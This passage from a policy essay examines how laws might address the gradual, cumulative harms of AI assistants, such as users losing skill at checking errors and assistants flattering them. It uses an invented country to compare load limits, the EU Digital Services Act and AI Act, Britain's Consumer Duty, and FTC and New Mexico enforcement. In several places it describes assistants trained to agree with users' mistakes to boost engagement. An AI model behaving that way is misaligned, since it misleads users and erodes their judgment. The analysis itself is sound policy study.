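| Largest | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
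| Middle | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Smallest | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Requiring every company to halve its contribution penalizes one that has already made its assistant safer, because its contribution was smaller to begin with. Equal allocations force the largest provider to cut its contribution by two-thirds and the smallest by a sixth. All three options use up the whole 3 points, so a fourth company could enter the market only if another company gave up part of its allocation.

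### Why the calculation breaks down

These are ordinary political disputes, which a legislature could settle. The more serious problem is that a regulator could not put any of these numbers in a permit. An AI company cannot measure missed errors the way a sewage plant measures the phosphorus leaving its pipe, because they happen later, when some of its 30 million users overlook something. The company is more like a fertilizer manufacturer, which sells the same bag to careful and careless farmers. The permit would have to limit something the company can count, such as hours of use, and nobody knows how many missed errors result from each hour.

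Counting hours also leaves out most of what Šucha wants to measure. A 50-year-old auditor who spends an hour a day with one assistant and a 12-year-old who spends an hour a day switching between four apps have the same daily duration of exposure, but the diversity and developmental timing of their exposure differ. Nelson notes that regulators can combine different kinds of impact in an index, as California does for pollution and other burdens on its communities. But an index needs a weight for each component, and Šucha does not supply any.

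What people do with the hour matters as well. In one of the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who had mainly asked an assistant for answers later did worse alone than those who had asked for hints or explanations. A cap on hours would restrict both groups equally. (Smog, by contrast, does the same damage however thoughtfully a person breathes it.)

Tradable permits would make the problem worse. Suppose again that the smallest provider's assistant does three times as much harm per hour as either of the others. If all three companies halve their hours, the rise falls to 3 points as planned. If the largest provider then sells the smallest one permits covering a tenth of the country's current use, the rise climbs to almost 3.9 points, even though total hours are unchanged and every company is within its limit.

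Even without trading, halving exposure may not halve the harm. According to Šucha, exposures might add up, make each other worse, or do almost nothing until they pass a threshold. If skills decline only after an hour of use a day, and every user currently spends two, halving everyone's use could eliminate the harm. But if the loss builds up each year and never reverses, halving use would only slow the rise from 1.5 points a year to 0.75, and the country, which is already over its limit, would keep moving further past it.

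Setting the diffuse term to zero also hid a problem. Suppose the true risk ratio is 1.10, so that AI caused 2.6 of the 6 points and something else caused the other 3.4. If the limit covers only AI, the providers are already below their 3 points and don't have to change anything. If it covers every cause, as a TMDL does, AI's share is 4 − 1 − 3.4 = −0.4 points, and even a total ban would leave the country short of its full margin of safety. The same test scores can therefore justify either doing nothing or banning the assistants, depending on how the legislature words the limit.

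The tolerated rise of 4 points is also invented, and a real country would have no established figure to use instead. A river's standard is based on a use, such as swimming. A legislature could similarly base its limit on how many people must be able to catch an error for juries or hospitals to work properly, but no study has established that number. Water regulators struggle with much easier questions. Experts who reviewed 25 TMDLs for GAO found that 17 did not show that addressing the causes they identified would help the water meet its standard.

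A regulator can sometimes aim for zero exposure when no safe level is known, as with lead in children's blood, but zero is a poor target for AI because exposure also does people good. Halving use in the invented country would eliminate 150 million conversations a day, and one more user in every 20 would catch the planted error. That might be worthwhile if the lost conversations were mostly idle flattery, but it would do serious harm if they were helping radiologists find cancers.

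Limiting each person's use would avoid having to divide a national total among companies, but it would not control the total. Nelson warns that limits per person can fail when the population grows, and growth in the number of users would have the same effect. If a limit halved the harm to each user, from 10 points to 5, and every adult then took up an assistant, the failure rate would be 45%, still above the 44% that the legislature would tolerate.

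### Limits for children and charges for testing

Time limits make more sense for children than for adults. A child who never learns to check things has no old skill to recover, so waiting ten years for dose-response data could be harmful. Parents and schools already restrict children in many ways without exact figures, as with bedtimes. Šucha suggests "developmental preservation zones", which would limit how far companies can optimize technology for engagement and similar goals during critical periods of development. The New Mexico court set a simpler limit for teenagers on Meta's platforms, 90 hours a month, while some chatbot laws require only reminders to take a break.

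A time limit for children would still be crude. If each assistant had a limit of an hour a day, a child in the invented country could get three hours by using all three. Counting time on the child's device would catch this without requiring the companies to pool their records, though it would miss any use on a friend's phone. The rule should also exempt teacher-led work, because otherwise it could block lessons like those in Sierra Leone, where sessions with an AI tutor raised math scores.

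A charge could be useful too, if it pays for testing. A charge meant to discourage use should reflect the damage done by an hour of use, which nobody can estimate. Šucha guesses that the mental and social capacities at stake are worth several percentage points of global GDP, but offers no calculation. A charge to fund testing would depend only on the cost of the tests. At $200 per person, a yearly survey of 16,700 people would cost about $3.3 million, or 11 cents for each of the country's 30 million users.

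Environmental regulators already do similar things. Each boat mooring in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park damages a little seagrass. Nelson describes how the authorities can make a mooring permit conditional on a payment, then pool the money to repair the park. The Seychelles' plan to rebuild its shark populations started with identifying and recording small-scale shark fishers, and left other measures for later. Šucha would also start by gathering information, spending the first three years testing groups with different levels of AI exposure. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would weaken if these tests found no link between exposure and mental or social capacities. If they found a link, the country would have some of the dose-response data that its load limit lacked.

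## Duties on large providers to assess and reduce risks to society

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest services to assess each year the risks they pose to society and to reduce the ones they find, even if nobody can prove an injury. Unlike a load limit, this duty applies without a legislature first choosing a number.

### How the yearly cycle works

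The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. Article 34 requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that come from the design or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

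CMPF, a research center on media freedom at the European University Institute, points out that the Act never expressly defines "systemic risk". It lists four areas instead:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, well-being and the protection of minors

A company rates how likely and how severe each risk is, considering factors such as its recommendation algorithms and content moderation. It must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year, although the company chooses the auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Approved researchers can ask for internal data. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual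 turnover.

Loss of judgment fits some of these areas better than others. The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, mentions only "serious negative consequences" for a person's well-being, and no one in the invented country has suffered such consequences from overlooking a wrong number. For civic discourse, however, the Act covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", serious or not. Voters who catch fewer errors are easier to mislead, so a regulator could reasonably put part of the loss under this heading, though it would be hard to justify including a bookkeeper's proofreading.

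The company is the first to decide what counts as a risk. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that there is no value-free way to define civic discourse or measure a platform's effect on it. A company can therefore choose a narrow definition without lying. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of companies' second round of reports on elections and civic discourse, examines, among other things, whether a company looks for risks in its own design or only in other people's misuse of its service. A company that looks only for misuse will not find deskilling, because people who let an assistant check their figures are using it as its maker intended.

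The threshold also affects how much of the harm the law covers. In the invented country, a threshold of a tenth of adults is 5 million users. If users of the three assistants are equally active, the providers have 15 million, 9 million and 6 million users, so the law covers all three. A threshold of 10 million would cover only the largest provider and leave out half of the harm.

### Fines for illegal goods, warnings about lawful feeds

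The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, against the social network X, for €120 million for breaching transparency duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026 it fined the online shop Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. In July it fined AliExpress, another online shop, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

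The Temu case is the most useful precedent for the invented country because the Commission did not have to rely on Temu's own figures. Regulators commissioned a mystery shopping exercise, and an independent organization tested the products, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that a risk assessment must rest on evidence and address the particular platform. In October the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised to use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A yearly planted-error test could give regulators similar independent evidence about AI assistants.

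But unlike an unsafe toy, an answer that saves someone the trouble of checking is legal. The Commission has only recently begun to challenge designs that do harm through lawful content. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Instagram and Facebook in breach for features that encourage addictive use. In November it made a similar finding about TikTok's main feed, which shows people more of whatever they have already watched. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that "endless and repeated exposure" to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health.

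This is the closest the Act has come so far to addressing diffuse, cumulative harm. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the exposure may do harm even if every video complies with TikTok's rules, much as 14,600 accurate and polite answers may leave someone worse at checking. Commission officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action like it anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*) and can still contest them before the Commission decides.

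TikTok had already acknowledged the problem in its 2025 risk report. It rated the wider category of "Online Engagement Risks" as Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. Its main safeguard is software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola objects that TikTok did not disclose how much repetition the software allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but those removals do not measure repeated exposure to videos that break no rule.

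Yearly reports can also become routine. In a preliminary finding, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. People who have become worse at checking may not notice it, so they would give a company much less reason to revise its report than scam victims, who know that their money is gone.

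### ChatGPT, designated as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot to face these duties, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

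The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites an example from Politico's reporting. The Act should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not when the user discusses whom to vote for. This is backwards for protecting human judgment, since the second conversation is much more likely to affect how the person weighs options. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, but that label might have implied that its answers are other people's content, for which platforms have some protection from liability.

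The risk assessment duty in Article 34 of the DSA may also cover ChatGPT's chat function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the article extends to a service's "related systems", and argue that the chat function could be one. This seems reasonable, because ChatGPT decides when to search and presents the result in the same conversation. If the Commission rejects this reading, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT picks its sources without assessing the effects on people who stop reading those sources.

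Some of the Act's other rules are hard to apply to a conversation. For example, large services must offer at least one form of recommendation that does not rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that ChatGPT might meet this rule by letting people switch off its memory of earlier chats. But a user can reveal their job, politics and mood within a single chat, and the assistant will use that information in its next answer. It may therefore still tailor its flattery to someone who has switched off memory.

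Access to data may be the most valuable result. Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data if their work helps to detect systemic risks or to assess the company's measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same right to get the usage data they need to study AI's effects on judgment, but they would first have to persuade regulators that a loss of judgment is one of the Act's systemic risks.

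### Models with systemic risk under the AI Act

The Digital Services Act regulates services, while the AI Act has a separate set of duties for the models behind them. These apply to the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. (The Act also bans certain manipulative uses of AI outright.)

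The duties for models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendments did not postpone the duties for the most capable models.

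Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and "harmful manipulation". The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

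Deskilling does not fit this description. An assistant that correctly adds up a column of figures for someone has not persuaded or deceived them, even if they become worse at adding. Sycophancy comes closer because it changes what people believe, and they may not notice. The Code emphasizes influence that people cannot reasonably detect and that works over several turns of a conversation. But flattery is usually a by-product of training a model to please its users, so it is hard to call strategic. The argument would be stronger against a company that discovered the flattery and kept it because people came back more often.

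The Code also requires signatories to look for further systemic risks, including risks to public mental health, democratic processes and society as a whole. A developer could add the gradual loss of judgment to its own list. The Act makes this difficult because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The losses in the invented country do not depend on such models, since even an old and mediocre one can check someone's spelling for four years.

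A regulator could answer that people rely more on a model as it becomes more capable, so the most advanced models cause most of the reliance. That may well be true, but a developer could reply that a risk shared by all models is not specific to its own models. The Code's text allows a willing company to study the problem but gives the Commission little basis for forcing a company to do so.

### A duty to check how customers fare

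Since July 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks, insurers and investment firms treat their customers, has applied the Consumer Duty. Its central requirement is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms have to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

They also have to monitor what happens to their customers, including whether some groups do worse than others, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. For example, if a bank writes to all its savers about a better account and few older customers switch, it may have to find out why and change the letter, even if every word of it is true. Where appropriate, the bank should test whether customers understand such letters before sending them. Testing whether users of an AI assistant notice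 planted errors would be similar.

One advantage of this approach is that a company can't use its market share to make its harm look small. In the invented country, the smallest provider accounts for 600,000 additional adults missing the error, which looks small in a population of 50 million. The Consumer Duty would direct that provider to look at its own 6 million users, who miss the error ten percentage points more often than non-users. The gap is the same for the largest provider.

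The provider would still need non-users for the comparison. It would also need a clear idea of a good outcome, which is harder to define for an AI assistant than for a savings product. Savers mainly want more money, but a person who asks an assistant to check a paragraph wants a correct paragraph and may not care about being able to check the next one alone. The FCA also accepts that firms need not protect customers from every risk, especially one that is inherent in a product and that the firm reasonably believes customers understood and accepted. An AI company could warn users plainly about deskilling on its sign-up page and argue that they had accepted the loss.

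The Duty also covers only a firm's customers, so the monitoring would leave out the 20 million non-users in the invented country, although the loss affects them too. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaking the Duty, because the FCA decided not to give them that right. Enforcement therefore depends on a regulator with enough staff to read the firms' results and challenge them.

### Loyalty and truthfulness

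Some legal scholars would give technology companies duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that online companies resemble these professionals because they know a great deal about their users, who must trust them and cannot easily check what they do. He proposed that these companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

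A duty of loyalty is well suited to addressing sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer models that flatter them. A company that kept such a model to increase usage would be putting its own interest ahead of its users', and showing a breach would not require proof that any answer was false.

A duty of loyalty is less useful against deskilling. An assistant that gives a finished answer to a user who wants one has not obviously betrayed that user. The user's short-term interest in finishing the job conflicts with their long-term interest in staying able to do it, and the duty does not settle which should take priority. A human tutor faces the same conflict, but the tutor's pupils have hired the tutor to teach them.

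Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe a duty to shareholders, who profit when people spend more time on a service. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company whose business depends on engagement could be loyal to both users and shareholders. A statute could put users first, but a court would then have to decide, feature by feature, which ways of making a profit were disloyal to them. The objection is weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions than for one funded by advertising, although a subscription company also wants customers to depend on its product.

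In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute introduce the term "careless speech" for chatbot answers that sound confident and helpful but contain small errors, misleading references or biased information. No one intends to deceive, and each mistake may be too slight to notice, but Wachter and her colleagues argue that the mistakes can add up to long-term damage to science, education and shared knowledge. They find no general duty in EU law to make chatbots truthful, and propose one for the companies that provide them.

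The proposal addresses a real cumulative harm, but not quite the one in the invented country, where every answer may have been true. A truthfulness duty could speed up the loss of skill, because people have less reason to check an assistant that is almost never wrong. That would not justify tolerating false answers. If the assistant's error rate fell far enough, people's work might contain fewer mistakes, at least when they could use the assistant, even though they were worse at spotting them.

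### Errors that pass from one professional to the next

A false answer from an AI tool can also spread after the conversation ends. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, describes how a lawyer can cite a case that an AI tool invented, another lawyer can copy the citation, and after enough repetitions it looks like established law. He argues that existing rules are badly suited to this problem. The EU's AI Act mostly addresses institutions, so it neglects the individual lawyer or doctor who uses a consumer chatbot. Professional liability rules depend on misconduct, and a person who passes on a convincing error may not have committed any.

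Haber cites a database with 979 cases of AI-invented material in court filings by March 2026, and an article that the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted because it had 18 references that no one could verify. These examples show that invented sources get into professional work. They are weaker evidence that the errors spread, because somebody caught the problem in each case.

Suppose three people in the invented country check a report separately. If each misses a given error 40% of the time, the error gets past all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If each misses it 50% of the time, it gets past all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A ten-point rise in each person's miss rate thus nearly doubles the number of errors that survive. Even more would survive if all three people relied on the same assistant and shared its blind spot.

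Haber proposes intervening at five stages: prevention would stop flawed answers from being produced, containment would intercept them before professionals adopt them, control would manage how AI enters professional work, mitigation would correct decisions that errors have already influenced, and resilience would prepare institutions for risks that change over time. For example, a court could automatically compare every citation in a filing with a database of real cases. This would catch invented cases no matter how poor the lawyers' own checking had become.

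That is a strength of the proposal, because it could reduce the damage even if no one knows how much skill people have lost. It works best for errors that checking a database can expose. If a lawyer cites a real case but misunderstands it, the citation would pass that check, and noticing the mistake takes judgment. Haber also offers the stages as adaptable principles rather than binding rules, so courts, journals and professional bodies would each have to turn them into duties, and none of them would be responsible for what happens across all the professions.

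### Three honest reports

The same gap appears when the invented country copies the EU's system. Each provider measures the harm from its own assistant and reports it truthfully.

| Provider | Extra users who miss the error | As a share of all adults | As a share of its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.5 million | 3.0% | 10% |
| Middle | 900,000 | 1.8% | 10% |
| Smallest | 600,000 | 1.2% | 10% |
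| All three | 3 million | 6.0% | 10% |

Suppose companies rate a risk as high only if it affects at least 5% of adults. Three companies could then each report a risk below that level even though the total is above it, and an auditor could confirm every figure. Šucha sees the same gap in AI governance generally, and Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, finds that legal frameworks in the United States, the EU and Japan either overlook some kinds of harm or fail to consider how they accumulate. Lu would require developers to assess the compounded harm, but a developer knows little about how people use its rivals' products.

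Requiring companies to report the last column would help, as the Consumer Duty suggests. This reporting works in the invented country because each person uses only one assistant. If everyone divided their time among all three in proportion to market share, the providers would add 5, 3 and 2 points to each user's risk, and each provider's share would look small again.

A provider that wants to reduce harm also risks losing users to rivals that do less. Suppose the largest provider starts giving hints before full answers, and this halves the harm to each user. If all its 15 million users stayed, 750,000 more of them would catch the error. If a third of them moved to rivals that still gave full answers at once, only 500,000 more would catch it, and the company would have lost 5 million users. Its managers could honestly tell a regulator that the measure was not proportionate.

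Defenders of the Digital Services Act can reply that it also gives regulators a role. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, works with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first of these reports, argues that the Board has to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society. This is essential for cumulative harm, because if three companies each report a small risk, a summary of their reports will not show that together the risks amount to a large one. Politics may also make the Board cautious. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the report repeatedly insists that the EU's rules do not threaten free speech, while the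 US government was comparing them to censorship.

A better sector-wide assessment would start with the regulator's own measurements. The Bank of England did something similar in an exercise that ended in 2024. It asked about 50 financial firms how each would react to the same market shock, then combined their answers to see whether their reactions would make the shock worse. A regulator in the invented country could publish the six-point rise as a single figure. Each company would then have to explain its part in that rise, instead of deciding for itself whether there was a problem.

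Someone would still have to act on the figure. The Digital Services Act allows the Commission to publish guidelines on particular risks and, if a significant risk involves several large services, to invite them to agree on a code of conduct with specific commitments. If all three providers in the invented country gave hints before full answers, and this halved the harm, 1.5 million more adults would catch the error, and users couldn't avoid the hints by switching among the three. But such codes are voluntary, and a new assistant with 4 million users would fall below the country's 5 million threshold. It could advertise that it always gives the full answer at once.

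## Market-wide rules against unfair and manipulative conduct

The invented country's duties on large providers would not cover an assistant with 4 million users, but consumer protection law would, because it applies to sellers of every size. Legislatures wrote this law in broad terms, so regulators can use it against a new product without waiting for a statute about AI.

Two practices can show how far it reaches. In the first, a provider notices that people return more often when its assistant agrees with them, and trains it to agree more. In the second, an assistant gives correct answers without sources or reasoning, so anyone who wants to check an answer has to start from scratch. Either could have contributed to the ten-point gap between users and non-users.

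### The American unfairness test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. According to the FTC's own later account, it applied "unfair" so broadly in the 1970s that Congress objected. The FTC narrowed the test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote the main points into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

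The 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" from substantial injury. But under a footnote, an injury can be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people". The FTC later applied this to Orkin, a pest control company that had raised the yearly fees of about 200,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed price. Orkin collected more than $7 million from the increases, roughly $35 per customer. A federal appeals court agreed in 1988 that the injury was substantial.

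In the invented country, as in the Orkin case, many people each suffer a small harm, but Orkin's customers had lost money. The FTC usually looks for a financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and does not ordinarily count "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm". A regulator should therefore find out how much money people lose by missing errors. If each of the 3 million additional adults who miss the planted error also overlooks $20 a year in wrong charges, the total loss is $60 million a year, which would be easier to defend in court than a score on a proofreading test.

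The word "speculative" would be a bigger obstacle in a real country. The Act lets the FTC act before an injury happens, but the FTC needs evidence that the injury is likely. The best experiments on AI and independent work lasted about 15 minutes, so a company could fairly argue that a loss of judgment over four years is still speculative.

The FTC also expects consumers to protect themselves by choosing a different product. It steps in when a seller creates or "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Flattery is one such obstacle, because people who enjoy it have little reason to look for another assistant. A user could get a second opinion on every answer, but the FTC accepts that some precautions, such as hiring experts to test every product, are too expensive to expect of consumers.

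Users can avoid hard-to-check answers far more easily, because they can ask the assistant for its sources, much as some people in the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues asked for hints. A regulator could reasonably reply that people do not notice a slow loss and so never think of avoiding it, but that argument would apply equally to calculators.

The last part of the test weighs harm against benefits, and the FTC must find a practice "injurious in its net effects". Training an assistant to agree has few benefits, since a less agreeable version could be just as fast and more accurate. Short answers, however, save time. If leaving out sources and working saves ten seconds of reading per conversation, then at 300 million conversations a day, users save about 300 million hours a year. Even if the practice caused the entire $60 million loss, it would cost people only 20 cents for each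 hour saved.

A regulator might want to add that a democracy needs citizens who can check things, but since 1994 the FTC may treat an established public policy only as evidence of unfairness, not as the primary basis for its decision. The FTC has also been reluctant to take on harms outside its expertise. Its 1980 statement describes a petition for fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans. The FTC turned it down because other bodies were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer slightly with each spray.

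### One company at a time, or one rule for all

The FTC mostly enforces Section 5 through individual cases. Sayyed (2026) lists four about misleading claims for AI products. In one, the company Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Such cases usually end in an order that binds only the company it names. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

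An order against the largest provider in the invented country would leave the other half of the market free to flatter its users. The order would also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security program, because the order did not tell the company what to do. An order to make an assistant "less agreeable" would have the same flaw. The FTC would need something it could measure, such as how often the assistant corrects a mistake planted in a user's message.

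The FTC can also demand documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported such demands in October. A similar subpoena in the invented country could reveal whether a provider's managers knew that users kept coming back because the assistant agreed with them.

If they did know, the practice may be deceptive as well as unfair. Deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people about something important to their choices. The FTC judges this by how a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of any group the company targets, would respond. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) applies the idea to AI. Under the proposal, a company may deceive its customers if it steers an assistant's output in ways they would not reasonably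 expect.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that AI companies have marketed their products, explicitly or implicitly, as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly steers a model away from the correct answer breaks that promise. Flattery fits this description well, because an assistant that endorses a user's wrong sum to please them has given up the correct answer for a goal the user doesn't know about.

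However, the FTC (2026) did not write the proposal with flattery in mind. Its announcement referred to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticized an AI law in Colorado. Comments closed on July 31, and even a final policy statement would not bind the courts. The comment from EFF (2026), a digital rights group, raises a free speech objection. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. ZwillGen has a point, because all training steers a model towards something. If a company trains its assistant on users' ratings, no untouched version exists to show how much the assistant would otherwise have agreed with people.

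A company may also be able to avoid a deception claim by describing its model's aims truthfully. It could announce that its assistant "aims to be supportive", and people might still miss errors at the same rate as before.

The FTC can bind a whole industry with a rule and seek a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. In the invented country, a rule could stop all three providers from rewarding their models for agreeing with users' mistakes, so no provider would lose customers to a rival that still did. But under a 1975 law, the FTC has to show that a practice is widespread, publish its proposal in stages and let opponents question witnesses about disputed facts. The agency spent more than five years on a rule to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and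 benefits.

Congress can also lose patience with a regulator. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the Washington Post's editorial board accused the FTC of wanting to become a "great national nanny", and Congress then cut back the agency's powers. The FTC was trying to protect children from an influence that worked slowly, through thousands of lawful advertisements. A rule to protect adults from convenient AI answers would probably be even less popular.

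### What counts as one violation

US states have their own consumer protection laws, some of which impose a penalty for each violation. State attorneys general can enforce these laws without waiting for the FTC. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the lawsuit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow, whether or not it succeeds.

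New Mexico has used its Unfair Practices Act against Meta twice in 2026. The Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. In the first case, the state argued that Meta had misled young people about the dangers of its platforms. Jurors had to count how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if they had known. They decided on 75,000 people and chose the highest penalty for each, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court:

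75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had wanted about $2.1 billion, and Meta said it planned to appeal, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put the penalty at $3 billion if the law, which dates from 1970, had kept up with inflation. (A judge added a separate $567 million in August, to repair a public nuisance.)

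The second case, about privacy, began with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In September a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders, about privacy and other subjects such as hate speech, were misleading. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data but notified them about only two apps out of thousands, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

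This jury instead multiplied the statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them, to get 43,899,720 violations. The average misleading statement therefore counted about 1.7 million times, in a state with 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million residents. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports that the jury also found five violations of a separate ban on unconscionable practices. Penalties of $5,000 per violation would have totaled nearly $219.5 billion. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

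Meta can appeal the order, and *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) quotes the company's chief legal officer as "confident we will prevail on appeal". Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said an appeal could take three or four years, and interest will accrue at 15% a year until Meta pays. Mathew has not yet decided whether to also order changes to Meta's conduct, such as the independent monitor the state wants.

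*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts expect Meta to challenge how violations are counted. One of them, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" If each person could count only once, the penalty could not exceed about $10.5 billion, even if the judge counted every resident of the state.

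The invented country would have the same problem. Suppose it has a law like New Mexico's, and its largest provider advertises that its assistant "will always tell you when you're wrong" while training it to agree with users.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement itself | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each user who would have refused the assistant if properly informed, say one in ten | 1.5 million | $7.5 billion |
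| Each adult who might have seen the advertisement | 50 million | $250 billion |
| Each conversation over four years | 219 billion | $1,095 trillion |

The second row follows the method of the March jury, and the third follows that of the September jury. None of the totals depends on how many people have become worse at checking, which greatly helps a state that cannot prove who lost what. Meta's lawyers complained that New Mexico never showed that anyone saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm, but the state still won. However, the penalty may be unrelated to the damage, since a provider whose false advertisement affected no one's judgment could owe as much as one whose assistant had made millions of people careless.

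The provider could also avoid everything in the table by withdrawing the advertisement. New Mexico's ban on deceptive practices applies to false or misleading statements, so a provider that flatters its users but promises them nothing is much harder to sue.

### The average European consumer

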